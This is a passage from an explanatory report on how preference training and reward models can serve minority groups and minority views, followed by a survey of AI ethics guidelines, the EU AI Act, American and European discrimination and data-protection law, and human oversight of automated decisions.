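3. During training, check which group's average reward is lowest and adjust the language model to raise it. Keep checking, because a different group may become the worst off.

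Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. After MaxMin training, the language model beat its starting version 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. After ordinary training on the ten-to-one data, those win rates were 55% and 45%.

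That comparison favors MaxMin, which seems to have been trained on data from equal numbers of raters in each group. Ordinary training on equal numbers gave 56% and 52%. Against that baseline, MaxMin's advantage for the second group was two to eight points across three such pairs of groups, on a test of only 50 prompts.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested what happens when the worst-off group supplies few of the ratings. Under MaxMin, which is designed to serve that group, the minority had to supply roughly 20% of the ratings before it did about as well as the majority. Below that share, there was too little data to estimate the minority's preferences well. The error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group that supplies 100 out of 10,000 has an error about ten times the majority's. Since the error depends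 on the number of ratings rather than the share, a minority share below 20% might be enough in a much larger dataset.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns shared features from everyone's comparisons, then estimates only how much weight each group gives each one. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each method served the minority on two tasks.

| Minority's share of ratings | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
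|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On the maths task, MaxMin was ahead once the minority supplied 15% of ratings, probably because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared features blurred its distinctive preferences. The experiments also suited SharedRep because the simulated groups always had something in common. In the maths task, both groups wanted correct answers, though the majority preferred short ones and the minority preferred step-by-step explanations. Groups that disagree about abortion may have much less in common.

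MaxMin's goal is disputable even with perfect data. Suppose one answer gives 99% of users a reward of 10 and the other 1% a reward of 4, while another answer gives all users 5. MaxMin picks the second, so 99% of users lose half their reward to raise the other 1% from 4 to 5. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* takes the average reward across types of user as the right target for a single model, which would favour the first answer.

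It is also hard to tell which group is worst off, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices but can change which group comes last. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, avoid this problem by measuring regret, or how much a group loses compared with a model trained for that group alone, so the extra 5 cancels out. In their test on simulated raters from four countries, minimising the largest regret reduced it from 3.18 under ordinary training to 1.73.

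### Weight in proportion to support

A developer may prefer to give each view the weight its supporters' numbers justify, without deciding who is worst off. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, do this without knowing which group anyone belongs to:

1. For each answer, find the rival that does best against it, and note what share of raters still prefers the original answer. Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival, so this share is a ceiling on the number who rank it first.
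2. Give each answer a probability proportional to its ceiling.

In the earlier example, 51 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. The ceilings are 51% for A, 49% for B and 0 for C, so the proportional rule reproduces the raters' first choices exactly. Ordinary training with β at 0.1 gave B 99.9% of the time. The 49 raters in the minority do worse under the proportional rule because B was their first choice as well as the compromise.

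With more answers, the ceilings usually add up to more than 100%, which weakens the guarantee. If the ceilings add up to 200%, each answer gets at least half its proportional weight.

No rule can guarantee every group some weight and also always choose an answer that beats all the others by majority vote. In the example, A beats both rivals, so always choosing it would leave the 49 raters who prefer B with nothing. Kim and colleagues added a setting that moves gradually from proportional weight to the majority's winner, and used it to measure the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With ordinary training, people preferred the recommended film to a randomly chosen one 78% of the time, compared with 60% under the proportional rule. A random recommendation would score 50%, so the proportional rule eliminated almost two-thirds of the improvement over chance.

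In return, every film got at least 49% of its proportional weight on average, whereas ordinary training left some with none. The rule also gave groups less reason to misreport their rankings. Doing so could raise the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 5.5 percentage points under ordinary training, but by only about 0.1 points under a nearly proportional version of the rule.

These benefits did not clearly carry over to a small language model. The rule was slightly more proportional than ordinary training for two of the three pairs of simulated groups, and less proportional for the third. It also took more computing power.

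### Asking raters to choose among three

Comparing answers in pairs can completely hide opposed groups of raters. Suppose half of all raters like formal answers and the other half dislike them just as strongly. Every comparison between a formal and a casual answer splits 50/50, as it would if no rater had a preference. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 econometrics proof, which implies that asking each rater to pick one of three answers can distinguish these two cases.

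In a hypothetical example, half the raters prefer formal answers and half prefer casual ones, and each rater chooses their preferred style over a neutral answer 88% of the time. When offered all three, the raters choose the neutral answer only 12% of the time and the formal and casual answers 44% each. If nobody cared about style, each answer would get a third. The neutral answer's low share therefore shows that there are two groups, even though no rater answered more than one question.

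The proof requires a very large number of raters, varied answers, and rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes that raters' choices reflect stable tastes. The repeat questions and abstentions that Saravanan and colleagues propose would help check that assumption.

Chidambaram and colleagues tried it on three invented personalities. Two were exact opposites, and each of these made up 30% of raters. The table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted that personality's choices. Guessing would score 50%.

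| Training | First opposite (30%) | Second opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Separate models, choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Separate models, choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate models, personalities known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices helped the two smaller groups a little and slightly hurt the largest one. Knowing each rater's group helped far more. A developer who can ask raters about themselves, or collect many choices from each, probably shouldn't rely on three-way choices alone.

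### Models for countries and for individuals

A developer can train several models instead of looking for one that suits everyone. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models built for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and Mexico. For each country, the researchers started from a general reward model and trained it only on comparisons where that country's raters disagreed with it. They gave less weight to the sharpest disagreements, which they thought were more likely to reflect mistakes or skewed opinions.

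The best version predicted 63.4% of raters' choices on average, compared with 58.6% for the general model and 62.1% for simple training on all of a country's data. Its largest gain over simple training was 2.5 points, for Canada, and it did very slightly worse for Chile and New Zealand. But on choices where a country's raters disagreed with the general model, the best version was right only 29% of the time. Training on the disagreements without reducing any weights raised that figure to 63% but cut overall accuracy to 47%. So the method improves its average partly by giving less weight to the strongest dissent, which is hard to defend if the aim is to represent a minority.

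Personalised models adapt to each user. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) describes two main methods. A developer can put information about the user into the prompt, or train a small add-on for each user while leaving the main model unchanged. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over ordinary models on a benchmark for personalised text, and argues that personalisation helps users with unusual preferences without making anyone else's answers worse.

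This is convincing for tone, length and technical detail. But adapting to users reduces their privacy, because a system that knows what someone likes to read can often infer their politics, health or sexual orientation. People with unpopular views may be most at risk from such a profile. Gârbacea suggests collecting as little data as possible and letting users inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned, though having less data also limits how well a model can adapt to a user.

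### Groups are not uniform

Most of these methods replace one average with several. MaxMin puts each rater in a single group, and a country model treats Mexico as having one set of tastes. A Mexican who disagrees with most Mexicans may be no better off. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model can exaggerate differences between groups when a prompt mentions a group.

Smaller groups reduce this problem but soon have too few people for reliable estimates. Sorting 1,000 survey respondents by five age bands, two genders and five religions produces 50 groups with an average of 20 members. In a group of that size, the typical random error in an estimated 50% share is about 11 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5/20)), so many apparent differences between groups will be due to chance.

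Grouping people by their choices is better than grouping them by demographics, because it doesn't assume that people who share a background share an opinion. Chidambaram and colleagues also let a rater belong partly to several groups. The proportional rule regroups people for each question by the answer they like best, so someone can be in the majority on housing and the minority on schools.

### Smaller echo chambers

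A personal model could put each user in an echo chamber. If it learns that a user opposes car-free streets, it may keep supplying arguments against them. That serves the user's opinion well, but the user and supporters of car-free streets never hear each other's views.

Gârbacea accepts this danger but argues that shared models narrow debate too, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that personalised models would do better. Gârbacea proposes personalising within limits and requiring some exposure to other views. Nobody seems to have tested whether users would accept this or switch it off.

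A simpler design would personalise the explanation and keep the substance the same. A chatbot could explain traffic planning in plain words to one resident and in technical terms to another, but give both the same three positions and the same figures for how much support each position has. This fits Gârbacea's rule that style can vary freely, opinions on values need safeguards, and facts, safety information and protection from harm to others should be the same for everyone.

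### When a minority view should get less space

Some minority views should not get equal space, most clearly those that contradict settled facts. If 5% of people believe that the Earth is flat, a model that matched the population's shares of opinion would give that answer to one user in 20. The model should give the established answer and can explain why some people reject it.

A judgement that a question is settled can be wrong. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for decades after he proposed it in 1912, and a chatbot then would have called it a fringe idea. It could still have explained Wegener's evidence and the geologists' main objection, that nobody knew what force could move a continent. A reader could then have noticed when that objection no longer held. Expert agreement also doesn't turn values into facts. For example, scientists can establish how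 much a carbon tax would cut emissions, but not how much a poor family should pay.

Dangerous advice needs a stricter rule, since a user may act on it before hearing the other side. A chatbot can report that some people believe a diet can replace insulin, but it should not offer this to someone with type 1 diabetes as one of two reasonable options. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill similarly argued that a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, where it is more likely to lead to harm.

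Minority views that deny other people's standing are harder to protect. If a chatbot gives equal space to the claim that an ethnic minority should not vote, it treats that minority's rights as an open question every time somebody asks, and so harms the group. A historian or a worried voter may still need an accurate account of who holds the view and why, so the chatbot shouldn't pretend the view doesn't exist.

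This exception needs narrow limits, because a majority can easily describe criticism as an attack on its standing. Arguing that a city should admit fewer migrants is different from arguing that migrants already there should have no legal protection. Outsiders also often condemn speech that members of the targeted group consider harmless, as the research on hateful posts found.

Finally, some decisions allow only one action, such as whether to open a street to cars on a given day or which drug to give a patient. If 80% of doctors would give a patient drug X and 20% drug Y, a model that matched those shares would recommend different drugs to identical patients at random. It should instead recommend the better-supported drug and mention the dissent if that could change the patient's choice, for instance because Y has milder side effects.

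### Majority authority and its limits

When a group must act together, one good reason to let the larger side win is that fewer people have to live with a decision they opposed. Another is that, for two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie, as the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952.

May's argument applies to people who share a decision and have a vote in it. Residents who vote on car-free streets have authority over those streets, but the raters who helped train a chatbot do not, because the residents never chose them. Even a fair vote decides only what the city will do, and the losing side may still be right.

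Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in 1831, argued in *Democracy in America* that an American majority could silence a writer without a censor or a prison, because anyone who crossed it lost friends, readers and any hope of a public career. He also thought that people who see each other as equals become reluctant to trust any one person's judgement but very ready to trust the public's. A chatbot that presents the common opinion as plain good sense could add to this pressure, even if it never refuses to discuss a topic.

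Mill argued that silencing a minority also harms the majority. The unpopular opinion may be true, or it may contain part of the truth that the popular one lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it forget why their own view is right. The first reason resembles the case for interviewing unusual job applicants, because an employer who never meets them can't learn that it misjudged them.

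In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill supported proportional representation, under which a minority of voters elects a minority of members. The majority would still win the votes in parliament, but it would have to hear the minority's arguments first. A personal model that gives the case against car-free streets only to people who already oppose them would not meet that standard.

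## What do ethical guidelines and laws require?

Developers don't have to use the methods above unless a rule or a customer requires it. Most existing rules protect minority groups from discrimination. Some also forbid treating people worse because of their opinions, but this does not ensure that an AI system's answers or summaries include those opinions. Few rules cover accurate records that reflect norms a society has dropped.

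### Ethical guidelines

Public bodies have written many sets of AI guidelines, none of them legally binding. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopted by the UN agency in November 2021, is among the broadest. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is much shorter. It comes from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which last revised it in May 2024. An EU expert group published guidelines in 2019 and turned them into a checklist for developers in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2019) covers courts. It was written by CEPEJ, part of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. NIST, the American standards agency, classified types of bias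 in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

| Guidelines | Minority groups | Minority views | Old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Training data should reflect the population | Users should have access to "a diversity of viewpoints" | Avoid "perpetuating" biased outcomes; keep checking data quality |
| OECD | "non-discrimination and equality" | Only through general terms such as "diversity" and freedom of expression | Not mentioned |
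| EU expert group | Avoid unfair bias against groups | Hire developers from varied backgrounds for "diversity of opinions" | Warns of "historic bias" in data |
| CEPEJ | Do not "reproduce or aggravate" discrimination | Take particular care with data on political opinions and beliefs | Warns that the trend in past rulings could become a norm |
| NIST | Describes bias that disadvantages social groups | Not covered separately | Lists historical bias as a type of systemic bias |

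The most direct protection for minority views is UNESCO's line on access to diverse viewpoints, which appears in a passage about automated content generation, moderation and curation. But "access" is a weak requirement, because a platform could claim to meet it by keeping an unpopular opinion on page 40 of its search results. The text also doesn't specify whether a single chatbot answer must contain several viewpoints or whether users need only be able to ask for them.

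UNESCO also wants training data to reflect each country's population, and the OECD wants governments to support "representative" datasets. Under either recommendation, a developer could still recruit a representative group of raters and store only the majority's label for each item. Representative data can also carry old norms forward. For example, if a firm has hired mostly men, a complete record of its hiring would reflect that pattern.

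The EU expert group recommends that developers remove discriminatory bias when they collect data, where possible. This helps if the collectors missed part of the population, but not much if the bias lies in the decisions that the data record. NIST describes that second problem better, noting that systemic bias need not involve conscious prejudice and can result from "the majority following existing rules or norms". That covers both favouring the majority and favouring the past, though NIST is concerned with the effect on social groups, not on opinions.

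UNESCO partly addresses old norms that survive as minority views. It asks governments to consider local customs and religious traditions but gives human rights precedence. An AI system could therefore explain a traditional view of women's work without using it to assess job applicants.

### When past rulings become a norm

Courts are a special case because they are supposed to follow some past decisions. Software that predicts rulings could also help make them fairer, since two people with the same injury should not receive very different compensation just because they had different judges. In spring 2017 the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai in France tested a program meant to reduce such differences. CEPEJ reports that the program added nothing to the judges' work and sometimes produced absurd results, because it failed to distinguish words that merely appeared in rulings from the reasons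 that decided the cases.

If the program were more accurate, the most common past outcome might become a standard that judges have to justify departing from, a possibility CEPEJ raises. Counting past outcomes would also ignore the ranking of courts. A supreme court judgment that overturns an old rule would count as one decision among thousands, although lower courts are supposed to follow it and the older rulings no longer reflect the law.

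CEPEJ also warns that compensation scales can become "representative only of themselves", because judges follow a scale and their awards then feed into the next one. Suppose a scale recommends €10,000 for an injury, based on past awards, but judges who ignore it now think €14,000 is right. If 80% of judges follow the scale and officials recalculate it each year from that year's awards, the next scale recommends

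0.8 × €10,000 + 0.2 × €14,000 = €10,800

After three years the scale has moved about halfway to €14,000. If every judge followed it, it would never move, even if they all privately thought it was too low.

These warnings come from a study attached to the charter. The charter's five principles say that judges should be able to examine the data behind a result and remain free to reject it, but they do not mention majority trends. The study adds that the parties to a case should learn how many decisions a scale uses, where they came from and how representative they are, so that they can dispute the scale in court. A lawyer could then argue, for instance, that most of the decisions date from before a change in the law. The charter is still in use, and CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025) is meant to help courts apply it.

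### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its main duties on bias apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit, public services, policing and courts. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The delay gives businesses time to prepare while officials finish the technical standards.

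Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2030. An employer could therefore keep using an old screening tool that reflects old norms, as long as nobody significantly changes its design.

**Article 10** covers the data used to train and test high-risk systems. It requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also:

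- state what they assume the data measure;
- look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination;
- take suitable steps to prevent or reduce the biases they find.

The first of these duties could have exposed the flaw in the health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because the developer would have had to write down that the program used medical costs as a measure of medical need. The article includes labelling and updating among the practices developers must manage, but it sets no maximum age for data and does not require developers to keep the labels of outvoted raters. But the explanatory text at the start of the Act warns that bias in historical data can gradually grow and reinforce discrimination.

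The EU AI Act doesn't state how equal a system's results must be. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, suggests that its rules for high-risk systems may refer to both traditional discrimination law and statistical measures of fairness. These can lead to different conclusions. For example, a hiring tool may be equally accurate for men and women but still select far fewer women.

Article 10 may protect people who hold minority opinions, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on "political or any other opinion". If a hiring tool marks down applicants who mention an unpopular campaign group, its developer has good reason to treat that as a bias to correct. But Article 10 does not require a system that summarises opinions to include the group's arguments.

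To test for such bias, a developer needs to know people's opinions, which European privacy law treats as sensitive data. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows that the Omnibus added Article 4a on bias detection, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for this work among the main changes. The delay covers only the chapter on high-risk systems, so developers can already use this permission, more than a year before they must look for bias.

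**Article 15** covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. This would apply to a policing program that updates itself daily using arrests made by the patrols it directs, if the law permits such a program at all. A firm that instead trains a new version every year on the previous version's decisions might argue that its system doesn't "continue to learn", but it would still have to check for the problem under Article 10, which specifically mentions outputs that influence future inputs.

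**Article 27** requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. If these facts change, they must update the assessment. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to do one, even though hiring tools count as high-risk.

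None of these articles normally applies when someone asks a chatbot whether a city should have more car-free streets, because general advice is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The EU law closest to that problem is the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms and search engines assess the risks they pose to freedom of expression, media pluralism and public debate. It gives them considerable discretion in how they respond.

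### American discrimination law

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so challenges to biased hiring tools mostly rely on older laws. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and another law protects people aged 40 and over. Neither covers political opinions. A few places, including Washington, D.C., ban discrimination based on political affiliation, but in much of the country a private employer can reject an applicant because of how they vote.

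The law addresses old norms more directly. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, and the company could not show that they predicted good work. The court ruled that even neutral practices are illegal if they "freeze" the status quo of earlier discrimination. Congress wrote this idea, known as disparate impact, into Title VII in 1991. An employer can defend a practice that disproportionately excludes a group by showing that the job requires it, unless a less discriminatory alternative would work as well.

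President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. He argued in the order that this liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates workplace discrimination, then decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. The order could not repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue. But they have to find their own lawyers and evidence, which is difficult for applicants who know only that a program rejected them.

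### A shortlist that passes the four-fifths test

Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

Suppose a city uses AI to shortlist people for an advisory panel on transport. The city receives 200 applications, and a fifth of the applicants oppose its plan for car-free streets. The table compares two possible shortlists of 48 people.

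| Group | Applicants | On shortlist 1 | On shortlist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Women | 80 | 18 | 18 |
| Supporters of the plan | 160 | 48 | 38 |
| Opponents of the plan | 40 | 0 | 10 |

On both shortlists, the selection rate is 30/120 = 25% for men and 18/80 = 22.5% for women. The ratio is 22.5/25 = 0.9, so both pass. But the first shortlist includes no opponents of the plan, while the second includes 25% of opponents and about 24% of supporters. A test based on sex cannot tell the two shortlists apart, and adding race would not help if opponents were spread evenly across racial groups.

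The city could calculate the same ratio for opinions, which would be 0 for the first shortlist and 0.95 for the second. It would have to ask applicants what they think, and some might lie to improve their chances. Asking could be worthwhile for a panel meant to represent residents' views. For most jobs, it would give employers information they have no good reason to hold and could easily misuse.

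The four-fifths test detects some inherited bias against minority groups. At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, human recruiters selected Black and Hispanic applicants at about 0.69 times the rate of all other applicants combined, and the standard model selected them at 0.29 times that rate. Both ratios fall below the test's threshold of 0.8, the model's by much more. But the test misses old preferences that affect the compared groups equally. If a firm has always favoured one university, and men and women attend it in equal numbers, a tool that copies this preference can pass.

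### City and state rules

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. An independent auditor calculates selection ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The published figure might help someone sue, however.

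*Null Compliance* (2024), a study in which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers' websites, found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have been complying with the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Employers with bad audit results may prefer to decide that their tools aren't covered.

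Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The law relies on publicity, so it can't achieve much if most employers publish nothing and the city rarely notices.

Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have stated explicitly that discrimination law applies to automated decisions. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and courts can consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias. This gives employers a reason to audit their tools before someone sues, although the regulations, unlike New York's rule, don't require every employer to do so. An applicant could also use the records to show that a tool was repeating decisions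 from an earlier period.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. The legislature delayed it, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law relies more on telling people about automated decisions and letting them correct errors or ask for human review. It drops much of the duty to look for patterns of discrimination that no individual could see.

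A federal executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the order, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. This objection would be fair if a law required a model to misreport facts, such as the number of women who run large companies. It is less convincing for hiring, because an applicant's low score may only mean that the firm rarely interviewed similar people, and correcting the score would not necessarily make it less accurate.

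### The Workday case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, whose products many large employers use. All the employers rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday argued that it was not the employer and did not make hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated some of the work of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Workday told the court that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Workday denies that its software discriminates,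 and neither ruling decided whether it does.

If courts hold suppliers responsible, one lawsuit can address a pattern across hundreds of employers, each of which sees only its own decision. Bommasani and colleagues found such a pattern of repeated rejections with a different supplier. The case also covers age, which New York's audits do not examine. It won't help people whom a system disadvantages for their opinions, unless those opinions are part of a religion.

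### "Neutral" models

The American federal rule that deals most directly with opinions in AI answers is a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put these requirements into their contracts.

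The order could benefit some minority views, since a model that hides its developer's politics would break the rule. But it applies only to models the government buys and targets deliberate choices, not the unintended sharpening effect of preference training. A model could also appear neutral by refusing to discuss a dispute, which would leave out every side. The order itself may not be neutral, because its main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the order's political opponents tend to support.

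A U.S. law requiring every chatbot to represent minority views would face a constitutional obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws on social media, the Supreme Court's majority said that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. Courts have not settled how far this protects chatbots' answers. Any country has good reason to be cautious about such a law, because the officials enforcing it would have to decide which minority views deserve space, and they usually answer to a government that the majority elected.

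## When must a person be able to intervene, and does it work?

Rules on data and testing will miss some biases, so most legal systems also want a person to be able to step in. Human intervention means that someone with the authority, information and time to change an AI recommendation can do so. It can happen at different points:

- **Approval before action:** a person decides every case after seeing the recommendation, as when a recruiter signs off each rejection.
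- **Monitoring with the power to stop:** the system acts by itself while somebody watches its results and can halt it.
- **Review on appeal:** the system acts, and a person looks at the case again if someone complains.

A recruiter who approves rejections one at a time sees each applicant, but may not notice that the tool rejects nearly everyone from one university. A manager who reviews a month of shortlists can spot that pattern, but can't easily tell which applicants deserved a place. Applicants who appeal can explain their own history, adding information that neither the recruiter nor the manager has. But people appeal only if they suspect that something went wrong, and they don't appeal when the tool unfairly favors them.

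### Oversight and explanations under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many hiring and credit tools. Its text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, makes developers design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
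- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any situation;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the Act's data duties, both articles take effect for stand-alone systems only in December 2027.

Article 14 gives people the power to intervene but does not generally require them to approve each recommendation. The exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage. Two competent people must separately check a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

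The duty on automation bias is weak, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still give in to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a developer who puts a warning on the screen can't stop an employer from giving each reviewer 300 cases a day.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* says that people can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. AlgoSoc adds that the right under Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. The right doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision.

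It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which predates the Omnibus, gives a start date of 2 August 2026. The chapter that the EU postponed does not include Article 86, but it does include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right has nothing to apply to before December 2027.

### Scores that effectively decide

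The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and currently offers more protection. Article 22 forbids decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

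The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by paying an employee to click "confirm". A German case partly closed this loophole. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the details a trade secret and said that lenders made the actual decisions.

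In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court checked each condition of Article 22. It held that a "decision" can include a credit score, and that SCHUFA had produced this one automatically. The score had a significant effect because, according to the German court, banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" if it is too low. When a lender draws strongly on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision, even if a bank employee formally rejects the applicant.

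The court also noted that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court added that a company can't refuse an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. It must let a regulator or court weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

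The SCHUFA ruling could affect hiring too. If employers reject nearly everyone with a low score from a supplier, the score itself may count as the decision. But the court did not say how often a firm must follow a score to be drawing "strongly" on it. A firm whose recruiters overturn one rejection in ten can't be sure whether the score counts as the decision.

Article 22 also has a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as political opinions and philosophical beliefs. A fully automated decision may use them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The rule protects people from decisions based on their opinions, but a system can still disadvantage them by using other data that seem harmless.

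The EU may loosen Article 22. The European Commission has proposed moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change. The Council had agreed its negotiating position by 22 October 2026, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February. The existing Article 22 applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

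### Britain and Canada

Britain has already loosened its version. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets organisations fully automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Organisations still can't fully automate significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as political opinions, except under narrow conditions.

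The British law is clearer than the GDPR about employees who only click "confirm". It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The definition of "meaningful" is still unsettled. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that on 31 March 2026 the privacy regulator opened a consultation on new guidance. Ministers can also define the term in regulations.

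Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal departments, requires more human involvement when a decision's effects are more serious. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. At levels I and II, where the effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, the system may decide alone. At levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard or impossible to undo, people must take part at specified points and a person must make the final decision. However, departments assess their own systems, which gives a busy one a reason to aim for level II.

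| Rule | What it requires | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can monitor, override and stop high-risk systems | No |
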